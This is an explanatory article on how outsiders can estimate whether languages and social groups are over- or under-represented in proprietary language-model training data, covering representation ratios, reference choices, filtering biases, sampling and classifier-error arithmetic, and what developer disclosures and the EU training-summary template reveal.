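# Auditing training data for over- and under-representation when the data is proprietary

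## What over- and under-representation mean, and what an outsider can see

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and work much better in some languages than in others. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, found that models' translation quality closely follows each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (the correlation with the logarithm of the share is 0.86). So people who speak a less common language, or who belong to a group that rarely appears in print, have a practical interest in how much of a model's training data is in their language or is written by or about them.

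Outsiders usually cannot measure representation directly because developers rarely publish pretraining data, the corpus for a model's first and most general round of training. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Data Mixture Inference* that this data remains a trade secret for the strongest models. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence in developers' documents, in public web crawls, in the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads), in the text a model generates, and in models that they train themselves for comparison. All of these methods aim to estimate a share, such as "0.5% of the text is in Swahili", but whether that share is too small is a separate question.

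### The representation ratio

A group is under-represented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of a reference distribution, meaning the set of shares against which someone has decided to judge the data. The difference between the two shares is a representation gap, and dividing one by the other gives a convenient measure of it:

representation ratio = group's share of the data ÷ group's share of the reference distribution

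A ratio of 1 means that the corpus share matches the baseline share. Suppose 5% of the world's people speak a certain language, which makes up 1% of the web and 0.5% of a model's training corpus. The ratio is 0.1 against speakers (0.5 ÷ 5) and 0.5 against the web (0.5 ÷ 1). Both figures are correct. The language's share of the web was already a fifth of its share of speakers before the developer collected anything, and the developer's choices then halved that share (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).

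Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to study who takes part in drug trials. *Underrepresentation of women in cardiovascular disease clinical Trials* divides women's share of participants by their share of patients, and treats a result below 0.8 as under-representation and one above 1.2 as over-representation.

Some auditors subtract instead of dividing, and this can change which group looks most under-represented. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compared the languages of 600 chatbot conversations, sampled from a public collection, with estimates of the languages of internet users. Chinese made up 1.8% of the conversations and 19.4% of users, a gap of 17.6 percentage points. Arabic accounted for one conversation and 5.2% of users, a gap of about 5 points. By ratio, Arabic is more under-represented, at about 0.03 compared with 0.09 for Chinese. Subtraction draws attention to large groups,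 and the ratio is more informative for small languages.

### Choosing the reference

"The web" can mean at least three different reference distributions. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from an observatory that studies languages online, estimates the languages of all web pages. Common Crawl holds only the pages that its software has collected. W3Techs (2026), a survey service, counts websites rather than pages. The table compares an imaginary corpus that is 45% English with these references and with the estimate of internet users.

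| Reference distribution | English share | Ratio for the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on the whole web (OBDILCI) | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Internet users (*Whose Facts Count?*) | 25.9% | 1.7 |
| Pages in Common Crawl (Burkert and colleagues) | 41.1% | 1.1 |
| Websites whose language is known (W3Techs) | 49.7% | 0.9 |

English is heavily over-represented in the top row and slightly under-represented in the bottom row. Estimates can differ far more for smaller languages. OBDILCI puts Tagalog at 0.76% of web pages, about 76 times the 0.010% of Common Crawl that Burkert and colleagues report. Hindi accounts for 3.77% of pages on the whole web but 0.75% of pages on the million most visited sites, a list that OBDILCI describes as strongly biased towards the main European languages.

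Counting speakers is also complicated because many people speak more than one language. OBDILCI estimates that first- and second-language speakers together total 1.44 times the number of first-language speakers. A data mixture (the list of every category's share) must add up to 100%, so an auditor who counts second languages should rescale the reference to match. In the invented example, 5% of people would become about 3.5% of the rescaled total, and the ratio would rise from 0.1 to 0.14.

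Better counts would narrow some of these differences, but the choice of reference would still depend on whom the auditor thinks the data should represent, and how much. Comparing with speakers treats every person as having an equal claim to representation. Comparing with the web isolates the effect of the developer's own selection and is fairer to the developer, who cannot collect text that nobody has put online, but it accepts the web's exclusions as the standard. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) estimates that about 2,000 languages, 27% of those it covers, are in vigorous use but almost absent online, so a corpus with almost no text in one of them could still score a perfect 1 against the web.

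Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call the choice of population "a crucial decision but not an obvious one". They were writing about who should take part in designing AI systems, but the point applies equally to data. Medicine has the same difficulty, even with much better records. Zaaijer and Groen (2026), in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, found that women made up on average 50% of participants in eight trials of treatments for complicated urinary tract infections. That matches women's share of the US population, but women are 76% of the patients, so their share of participants was 0.66 times their share of patients. Zaaijer and Groen call even the patient figures a pragmatic benchmark, since they depend on who sees a doctor and whose symptoms doctors recognise.

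An auditor can also reject proportionality altogether. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) contrasts a "miniature", a sample that copies the population's proportions, with "coverage", a sample that includes every relevant part of the population in whatever proportions. The two can conflict, because a model may perform poorly for a small group even when the group's share of the data is exactly proportional. By the figures of Burkert and colleagues, Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers and makes up 0.038% of Common Crawl, which is nearly four times as much per speaker as English but less than a thousandth as many pages. The representation ratio detects departures from a miniature, so an auditor who cares about coverage also needs the absolute amount of text.

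### Units, repetition and stages of training

Shares also depend on the unit of measurement. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, describes a training corpus with 32,404 Dutch documents and 17,672 Greek ones. The Greek text is nevertheless larger in bytes, at 108 megabytes compared with 71 for the Dutch.

Part of that reversal comes from how computers store letters. In the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, and a letter in any other script takes two or more. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) measures the effect by comparing translations of the same content. It defines a language's byte premium as the number of bytes a text takes in that language divided by the number it takes in English. The premium is 5.10 for Burmese and 4.34 for Georgian, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. An auditor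 who measures shares in bytes will therefore overstate how much content a model was trained on in many non-Latin scripts, often those of languages with little data. Counting in tokens, the units a tokenizer produces, causes similar distortions, which vary by tokenizer. Correcting for the premium makes sense for measuring how much content a corpus holds. In tests by Arnett and colleagues, the corrected shares predicted model performance in each language better than the raw ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

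The mix of text a model is trained on can also differ from the mix in the corpus, because developers sample some sources more heavily than others and repeat scarce text. If the developer in the invented case used the language's 0.5% four times in training and everything else once, the language would make up about 2% of the training text. Its ratio against the web would rise from 0.5 to 2 without any new text. In their experiments, Hayase and colleagues similarly duplicated text in languages that had too little of it until each reached its intended share.

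Large shifts can happen unintentionally. *TokEval* built its corpus by drawing documents one at a time, picking each language with a probability proportional to its estimated number of characters in FineWeb-2, a public multilingual web corpus. Russian documents were long, averaging about 8,500 bytes compared with 3,400 for Chinese. Russian ended up with 54.2% of the multilingual bytes, compared with 32.9% across the same 30 languages in FineWeb-2. Chinese fell from 11.8% to 3.9%.

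A model also has more than one training set. Developers build the tokenizer from a sample of text, pretrain the model on a much larger corpus, and then fine-tune it on a smaller, selected dataset. A language's share can differ at each stage. Some of the tokenizers in *TokEval* were built from text in six languages, while the models that used them were pretrained on 31. An auditor who treated those tokenizers as a record of the pretraining data would have concluded that 25 languages were missing. Hayase and colleagues say the tokenizer's sample should ideally resemble the pretraining data, but auditors can't assume that developers follow this advice. A claim about under-representation can be checked only if it specifies the stage, the unit and the reference.

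### Text by a group, about it, and in its language

Language is the easiest category to measure because software can identify it, and auditors often use it as a proxy for people, but the proxy can be badly wrong. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 8.3% of the Turkmen pages, compared with 1.0% of the Russian pages. A count by language would attribute all the Uyghur text to Uyghur speakers, including the pages that governments chose to publish.

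Text about a group is also distinct from text in the group's language. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) examined entries for people in Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia. Hindi is listed as a language of only 0.17% of these people, yet 18.2% of the entries have a name label in Hindi. Most of that Hindi text must therefore be about people whom the database does not list as Hindi speakers. An audit could accurately report a fair amount of text in Hindi but very little text about Hindi speakers.

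For groups that have no language of their own, such as women or a religious minority, an auditor can measure representation only by authorship and subject matter. Both are harder to establish than language, because many web pages do not name an author and a text can mention a group without being about it.

### Group distribution shift

Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, give under-representation a formal definition, on which they then build an audit. They write D for the "normative" distribution, the one a model should learn from, and D′ for an alternative from which the developer may have drawn the data instead. Each record has input features x, an outcome y that the model has to predict, and a group z. D′ is group-shifted from D if two conditions hold:

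- P(x, y | z) is the same under D and D′, for all values of x, y and z;
- P(z) differs between D and D′ for at least one group z.

In a group shift, each group's share of the data can change, but the mix of data within each group stays the same. Deleting nine in ten Swahili documents at random from a corpus produces a group shift. Deleting every Swahili document except encyclopaedia articles might reduce Swahili's share by just as much, but it is not a group shift because it also changes the mix of Swahili text.

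The definition leaves the choice of the reference, D, to the auditor. Juarez and colleagues mention two candidates, the US population and a set with equal numbers from each group. A corpus could be group-shifted from one and not from the other.

The condition that data within each group stays the same makes the mathematics tractable, but real data collection often breaks it. Juarez and colleagues give the example of a lender whose data leaves out poor neighbourhoods, where racial minorities disproportionately live. Minorities' share of the data would fall, as the definition requires, but the minority applicants who remained would be richer than minority applicants in general, so the data within the group would change too. Methods that estimate shares from text often rely on a closely related assumption called label shift, which holds that the shares of categories differ between two sets of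 text but the text within each category is similar. When that assumption is false, a method can mistake a change in the kind of text within a category for a change in the category's share.

### Levels of access

How much of this an outsider can establish depends on what the developer lets them see. Without the developer's cooperation, an auditor has published documents and sometimes the tokenizer, which some companies release so that customers can estimate the cost of their queries. Black-box access lets the auditor only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the least an audit should have, because it yields evidence about the system under audit. Grey-box access adds knowledge of how the developer trained the model and some data similar to the training data. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's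 internals, including its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. An auditor can count what is in the training data only with a further level of access, to the data itself.

Many developers now let anyone download a model's weights, but they rarely share the pretraining corpus, as Hayase and colleagues point out.

The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are not standard, so a reader has to check what each author means by them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for the logs and prompts available to a company that runs someone else's model. Juarez and colleagues call their audit black-box, although their auditor also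 knows the learning algorithm, the size of the training set and the normative distribution. By the definitions above, that is grey-box access, so their results give little evidence of what an auditor could achieve with queries alone.

Auditors who work from a trained model use two techniques that began as attacks on privacy. Membership inference tests whether a given document or record was in the training data. A positive result for a Tamil newspaper article would show that the article was in the training data, but not whether Tamil made up 0.01% of the corpus or 1%. Property inference, also called distribution inference, estimates a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of women in it, without having to identify any individual record. That share is the numerator of the representation ratio.

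## Counting samples from open corpora and public web crawls

The simplest way to find a group's share of a corpus is to read a sample and count. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because the training data is secret, but researchers and some developers have published similar corpora, mostly Common Crawl pages cleaned and filtered by software. Audits of these open corpora suggest what gaps a secret corpus may contain and how they could have arisen. They also show how easily a count can go wrong even when the data is public.

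### How filtering changes the shares

The best-studied example is C4, an English corpus built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. One of its filters discarded every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the corpus with and without this filter, using a classifier to assign each document to a variety of English. The filter removed about 8% of all documents, but 42% of those classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents that remained.

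Much of the removed text was not obscene. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity.

The word list also changed the mix of text within a group, so its effect was not a pure group shift as defined earlier. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical features of African American Language, their term for the same variety. Omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was one of the most common features before the word list was applied, but was much less prominent in the filtered version.

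Developers now rely more on trained classifiers than on word lists, but filtering still favours some groups' text over others'. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American Language. One reason is that many quality filters learn to recognise text that resembles chosen examples of good writing. Filters trained on Wikipedia and similar pages tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

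The direction of the effect depends on the filter, however. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters had their largest impact on mentions of men, and that this was not a by-product of removing toxic text, most of which stayed in. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged slightly fewer of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%). The comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these figures are not removal rates. They show that two filters with similar aims can affect the same group in opposite ways, so an auditor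 who knows only that a developer "removed harmful content" cannot tell which groups lost text.

### Text in the wrong language

In multilingual corpora, the language labels are also often wrong. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, asked volunteers to check up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. In 87 collections, fewer than half of the lines were usable, and in 15 none were. The unusable lines were in another language, faulty translations or not language at all. In mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, much of the "Shona" text was Kinyarwanda and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana.

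Taking the language labels at face value would overstate how well many small languages are represented. Averages weighted by the size of each language obscure this problem. 92.7% of the mC4 sentences were correct by that measure, but only 72.4% were when every language was weighted equally. When Kreutzer and colleagues filtered one dataset again with a stronger language identifier, the proportion of genuine Lingala rose from 8% to 80%, but half of the genuine Lingala sentences were lost.

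### How many documents to read

Suppose an auditor draws n documents at random and finds none in a certain language. If the language's true share is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 1,000 documents contain no hits, the share is probably below 0.3%, and if 100,000 contain none, it is probably below 0.003%. By the same rule, a collection in which Kreutzer and colleagues found no usable lines among 100 could still be up to 3% usable.

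A sample can entirely miss a language variety whose share of the corpus is tiny. Deas and colleagues' classifier labelled 0.007% of documents in the open corpus RedPajama as African American Language. At that share, an auditor who read 10,000 documents would have about an even chance of finding none.

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) found the same problem at a much larger scale in *FineWeb-CLaR*. They labelled web pages by region and cultural topic, and counted a combination as covered if it had at least 50 documents. Early versions of the analysis used only about a fiftieth of the English pages, and the Caribbean appeared to lack coverage on every topic. When they used all 30.9 billion documents, every combination passed the threshold, which showed that the apparent gap came from the sampling.

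Measuring a share takes more documents than detecting one. The standard error of an estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n). To make it a fraction r of the share itself, the auditor needs

n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

For a share of 0.1% and a standard error of 10% of that share, n is 0.999 ÷ (0.001 × 0.01), or about 100,000 documents, of which about 100 would be hits. The 95% interval would still run from about 0.08% to 0.12%, and narrowing it to within 10% either way would take about 384,000 documents. The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so an auditor allowed to sample a secret corpus by agreement would need the same sample sizes.

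The formulas assume that the auditor draws each document independently. Drawing whole files is easier, but documents stored together tend to be alike. Deas and colleagues sampled files containing 38 million documents from FineWeb, a large English web corpus, and estimated a share of 0.03% with a 99% margin of error of 0.005 percentage points. An independent sample of the same size would have given a margin of about 0.0007 points. Their margin was about seven times wider, so their sample was about as precise as an independent sample roughly one-fiftieth its size.

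### Correcting for labelling errors

Nobody can read 100,000 documents for every group, so auditors use classifiers, and a classifier's mistakes do not cancel out. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the proportion of documents in the category that the classifier labels correctly. Specificity is the proportion of documents outside the category that it correctly leaves out. The observed share consists of the true members that the classifier catches plus the non-members that it lets in:

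observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, a true share of 1% gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0189. The auditor sees 1.89%, nearly double the real figure, and more than half of the labelled documents do not belong. Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

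and therefore

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, dividing 0.0089 by 0.89 recovers the 1%. The table applies the same error rates to other shares and lists the sample size needed for a 10% standard error if the labels were perfect.

| True share | Documents needed | Observed share | Labelled documents that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 9.90% | 9% |
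| 1% | 9,900 | 1.89% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 1.09% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 999,900 | 1.01% | 99% |

When a language's true share is below about 1%, its observed share mostly reflects the classifier's false positives. If the true share fell a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, the observed share would fall by less than half. A hundredfold gap between two languages could therefore look like a modest difference.

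The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it. If the real specificity in the example were 98.5% instead of 99%, an observed 1.89% would correspond to a true share of 0.44%. At 98% the formula would return a negative number. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 hand-checked documents from outside the category, and even then the corrected share would be uncertain by about 0.11 points, or a tenth of its value. (With many categories the same idea requires a table of how often the classifier confuses each pair, which matters when auditors estimate a mixture from generated text.)

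The error rates must also be measured on text like the text under audit, which is the label shift assumption again. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight language identifiers on 373,230 lines of web text labelled by volunteers, mostly native speakers. GlotLID, which had the widest coverage, scored 68.6 out of 100 on the languages it supports, on a measure that penalises both missed text and false labels. It scored 96.5 on a standard test set of clean, professionally translated sentences. An auditor who used error rates from the clean test would correct far too little.

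There is an alternative that avoids specificity. An auditor can read a sample of the documents that the classifier labelled, find the proportion that are right, and calculate

true = observed × proportion right ÷ sensitivity

Sensitivity is difficult to measure here because it requires finding documents that the classifier missed, which for a rare language are scattered among billions of others. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues considered it unrealistic to have volunteers read random web pages until they found their own language, so they chose pages that existing identifiers had already picked out. The test therefore excludes text that all the identifiers miss, so the measured sensitivity is probably too high.

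### Labelling places and people

Software can check a page's language label against its text, but a text's geographic origin is harder to establish, and the usual proxies disagree. Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 C4 pages and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Indian and Nigerian websites often rent servers abroad, however, which may explain part of the gap.

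Al Ghussin and colleagues instead used web addresses, such as those ending in a country code, but could assign a region to only 25.6% of documents. Even among their most confident labels, the region matched the server's country in 21.9% of cases and the region declared in the page's code in 41.4%. They advise against reading the labels as the location or identity of authors. The unlabelled documents are also unlikely to be a random sample. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that few pages in many African languages have national web addresses. A count based on addresses could therefore miss the regions an auditor most wants to measure.

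Auditors of captioned image collections count the countries named in the captions. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions over-represent the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and under-represent African and South American countries, while Japan is the most common country in Japanese captions. These counts measure only the images' subject matter. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) points out that a caption naming Kenya does not show that a Kenyan took the photograph, and that captions naming no place are not counted.

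Spelling and vocabulary provide a cleaner signal. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted occurrences of 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six open pretraining corpora. American spellings made up between 73% (Wikipedia) and 87% (a collection of books) of the matches. They call this over-representation, but they tested it against an even split. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so its proportional share between the two would be about 83%, and most of the corpora fall below that. American English is clearly over-represented only if the reference population also includes countries such as India and Nigeria, where schools and newspapers largely follow British conventions.

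Labelling individual authors by gender or ethnicity is contested on both ethical and practical grounds. Dodge and colleagues called it "both infeasible and ethically questionable" and measured dialect instead. Writing is weak evidence of identity. The dialect classifier used by both Dodge and colleagues and Deas and colleagues was trained on tweets matched to the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, but many African Americans do not write in the dialect, and other people do. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check the classifier's labels on C4. The annotators found features of the dialect in 44.7% of documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or names of musicians. Of the texts in filtered C4 that did contain such features, the annotators thought 51% were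 unlikely to be by a native speaker, including marketing posts by companies. The 0.07% reported for C4 could therefore differ substantially from the true share of text written by speakers of the dialect, but the size of the error can't be estimated without a figure for missed documents.

The ethical objection would remain even if the classifiers were accurate. Inferring ethnicity from style relies on a stereotype of how a group writes, and inferring gender from a name usually forces people into two categories. Both attach sensitive labels to people without their consent, and others could reuse those labels for profiling. But without any labels, auditors cannot detect that a filter is removing a minority's writing. As a compromise, *AboutMe* (2024) uses website owners' descriptions of themselves. This respects people's own account of who they are, but it covers only those who choose to publish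 one, and they may not be typical of their group.

### Common Crawl as a stand-in

When a corpus is secret, an auditor can measure Common Crawl instead and assume that the developer's data is similar. This assumption has some basis, since filtered Common Crawl supplied about 60% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the last leading commercial models with a published breakdown. Anyone can download the crawl and repeat the count. The crawl is also good evidence of scarcity, because if it holds only a few thousand pages in a language, a developer who relied on it cannot have found many more there.

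A public web crawl is weak evidence of what the developer kept. Filtering and removing duplicates cut GPT-3's Common Crawl data from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) found in *FineWeb2* that about 40% of Common Crawl documents passed their test for English, while Nayeem and Rafiei give English as 92.65% of GPT-3's training data. An auditor relying on the crawl would have estimated that about 60% of the data was in other languages, roughly eight times the real figure of 7.35%. The two percentages may use different units and the crawls date from different years, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of that size.

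Small technical settings can also change a language's share. A language identifier gives each label a confidence score, and developers discard documents that score below a threshold. Penedo and colleagues found that the best threshold for Swahili removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili. A developer who chose a lower threshold could report nearly three times as much Swahili from the same pages, much of it probably mislabelled or of poor quality. Islam and Zaman (2026) observe in *What Carries Forward?* that naming Common Crawl as a source does not disclose which material a developer selected or how the developer transformed it.

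A public crawl is a more reliable stand-in for a proprietary corpus when the share being measured varies little among open corpora built from that crawl. RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu both consist entirely of Common Crawl pages. Deas and colleagues count 0.12% of documents as African American Language in RefinedWeb but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Because these shares differ by a factor of about 130, the crawl is a very poor guide to this group's share of a proprietary corpus. American spellings, by contrast, make up 75% of the matches in C4 and 77% in RefinedWeb, so an estimate of their share from public data is probably close for any corpus made mainly of filtered web pages.

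This check covers only the part of the training data that came from the web. Developers also license books and news archives, use conversations with their own customers, and train on synthetic text generated by other models. None of this has to resemble the crawl. For example, a language might make up 0.1% of a developer's filtered web pages, which are 60% of the training text. If the other 40% contains none of the language, its overall share is 0.06%. If the language makes up 1% of that other text, its overall share is 0.46%, almost eight times as much. No count of public pages can distinguish the two cases.

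## What developers' documents and legally required summaries disclose

Developers could publish what a count of public web pages leaves out. A few did so voluntarily in the early 2020s, and the European Union and California have since passed laws that require some description of the training data. These disclosures are often the only direct statements about a secret corpus, but they rarely give the figure an auditor most needs, the share of the text in each language or from each group.

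### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

Researchers designed standard forms for describing data several years before these laws. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a list of answers to standard questions about its purpose, contents and collection. One question is whether the dataset is a sample of something larger and, if so, whether it is representative. Another is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups or genders, and how large each one is. Full answers to both would supply each group's share of the dataset and a reference distribution to compare it with.

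In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of text and speech. In these, a dataset's builders record which variety of a language it contains (Indian English, say, instead of just English) and what they know of the speakers' age, gender, ethnicity and first language. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, mainly describe a finished model's uses and performance. Where training data is proprietary, Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to give at least basic details of how much of it comes from each group.

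Developers can ignore these forms or fill in only the parts they like. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Only 44.2% of the models had a model card, and the cards varied widely in structure and content.

### What developers disclose about 41 models

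Islam and Zaman checked how much developers disclose about pretraining. They read the official documents for 41 entries (single models, or groups that share a report) from 17 model families. They scored each entry on 24 indicators from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers run by researchers at Stanford University. An entry scores 1 on an indicator if its documents meet the whole definition, and 0 otherwise. ChatGPT extracted the evidence and suggested scores, and both authors checked every score.

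Of the 41 entries, 27 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model but the developer shares little of the data or code behind it. The other 14 are open-source, with training code and data that outsiders can obtain. The table shows how many entries met each of seven data indicators.

| What the documents disclose | Open-weight (27) | Open-source (14) | All (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | 23 | 14 | 37 |
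| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| The five largest public sources | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the dataset | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Share of each main language | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of each main domain, such as news or code | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A named outside party with access to the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the developers state how much data they used, but only five of the 37 entries that give a size also give an adequate breakdown by language or domain.

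A developer can score zero despite disclosing something on the subject, because a zero means only that the documents fall short of the indicator's definition. The last row is the clearest case. Even the 14 open-source entries score zero there, although anyone can obtain their data, because their developers had not named an independent organisation with access, as the definition requires. Similarly, none of the 14 developers published an adequate table of language shares, but an auditor can calculate the shares from the data.

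The definition for languages requires a developer to report the share of documents in every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, and to explain how it identified the languages. But most languages fall far below 1%. Icelandic, at 0.038% of Common Crawl, could be missing from a table that fully met the definition. A reader would learn only that its share was under 1%. Since Icelandic speakers are about 0.005% of the world's population, the language's representation ratio could be anywhere from 0 to about 200.

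The two entries that met the language indicator were the first Falcon models, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, and Meta's Llama 2. No later release from either family in the sample met it. Islam and Zaman compared each release with the one before it, which gave 24 comparisons in ten families. Total scores fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Islam and Zaman gave credit for earlier documents only where the developer had stated that they still applied, so a developer who kept the same data without saying so would have lost the point even if it had not withdrawn any documents.

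The Llama family illustrates what an auditor loses when broad categories replace named sources. For Llama 1, Meta listed seven sources with each one's share of the training text: Common Crawl (67%), C4 (15%), the code-sharing site GitHub, Wikipedia and books (4.5% each), scientific preprints (2.5%) and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites (2%). Outsiders can sample most of these sources themselves and combine the results:

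group's share of the corpus = sum over all sources of (source's share of the corpus × group's share of the source)

Suppose an auditor finds that text about Kenya makes up 0.1% of the two web sources, 0.3% of Wikipedia and none of the other sources. Its estimated share of the corpus is 0.82 × 0.1% + 0.045 × 0.3%, or about 0.096%. Without Meta's proportions, the auditor would know only that the share was between 0 and 0.3%. The estimate would still not account for any change Meta's filters made to the share within a source.

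Meta described the Llama 2 corpus as a new mix of publicly available sources, without naming them. For Llama 3.1 it gave proportions again, but only for four categories: general knowledge (50%), mathematics and reasoning (25%), code (17%) and multilingual text (8%). Outsiders cannot sample a category such as "general knowledge". If the other three categories are mostly English, text in other languages is probably limited to about 8% of the corpus, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that is Hindi or Swahili. Meta reported using software that can identify 176 languages, so it could presumably have published the amount of text in each.

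Llama 3.1 still scored higher overall than Llama 2, with 8 points out of 24 compared with 6, because Meta described its data processing and hardware in more detail. The total is a poor guide to what Meta disclosed about languages, since the language table was among the information it left out for Llama 3.1.

### Models that companies offer only as a service

The sample excludes models whose weights are secret, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also favours well-documented models, because a model normally needed a technical report to be included. The index that supplied the indicators does cover the companies behind closed models. According to Islam and Zaman, transparency improved in the index's 2024 edition but declined again in the 2025 edition, with persistent gaps in what companies disclose about data and computing power.

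The Stanford CRFM's 2025 *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, quotes Anthropic's description of the data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic lists public information from the internet up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that it generated itself. This list of source types is fairly full but gives no proportions, so an auditor could not use it for a calculation like the one for Llama 1.

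### The EU template, field by field

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The table lists the form's fields and what each one could reveal about a representation gap.

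| Field | What the provider enters | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Size | For text, one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | The rough scale of the whole corpus |
| 1.3 Languages | A description of the languages covered, especially official EU languages | Whether a language is present |
| 1.3 Other characteristics | National, regional or demographic features, where the information is readily available and relevant | Possibly a gap, if the provider chooses to mention it |
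| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the rest | The make-up of the named datasets, which outsiders can count |
| 2.2 Licensed and private datasets | For licensed data, only the type of media; for unnamed private data, a general description including languages | Little |
| 2.3 Crawled websites | Geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics, and a list of the main domain names | The likely languages and countries of the crawled text |
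| 2.4 User data | The services that supplied it and the type of media | Nothing about who the users are |
| 2.5 and 2.6 Synthetic and other data | The models that generated synthetic data, and a description of any other sources | Little |
| 3 Processing | How the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | Little about quality filters |

The summaries have no field for the percentage of text in a given language or from a given group. The Commission states that providers need not disclose the exact mix of sources, and it links this limit to protecting trade secrets. This fits poorly with one of its own aims for the summaries, which is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and guard against discrimination.

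The description of languages also covers all the training data together, so an auditor cannot tell whether a language appeared in pretraining, fine-tuning or both. Field 1.3 concerns the data after processing but before training, so the summary would not show whether the developer chose to repeat scarce text several times.

Fields 2.1 and 2.3 are the most useful because they can lead an auditor to text that anyone can examine, but both give more detail about large sources. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, far more than most languages have online. A dataset that supplied nearly all of a model's Yoruba text could therefore go unnamed. The provider could list languages in the general description of smaller datasets, but the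 form doesn't require it.

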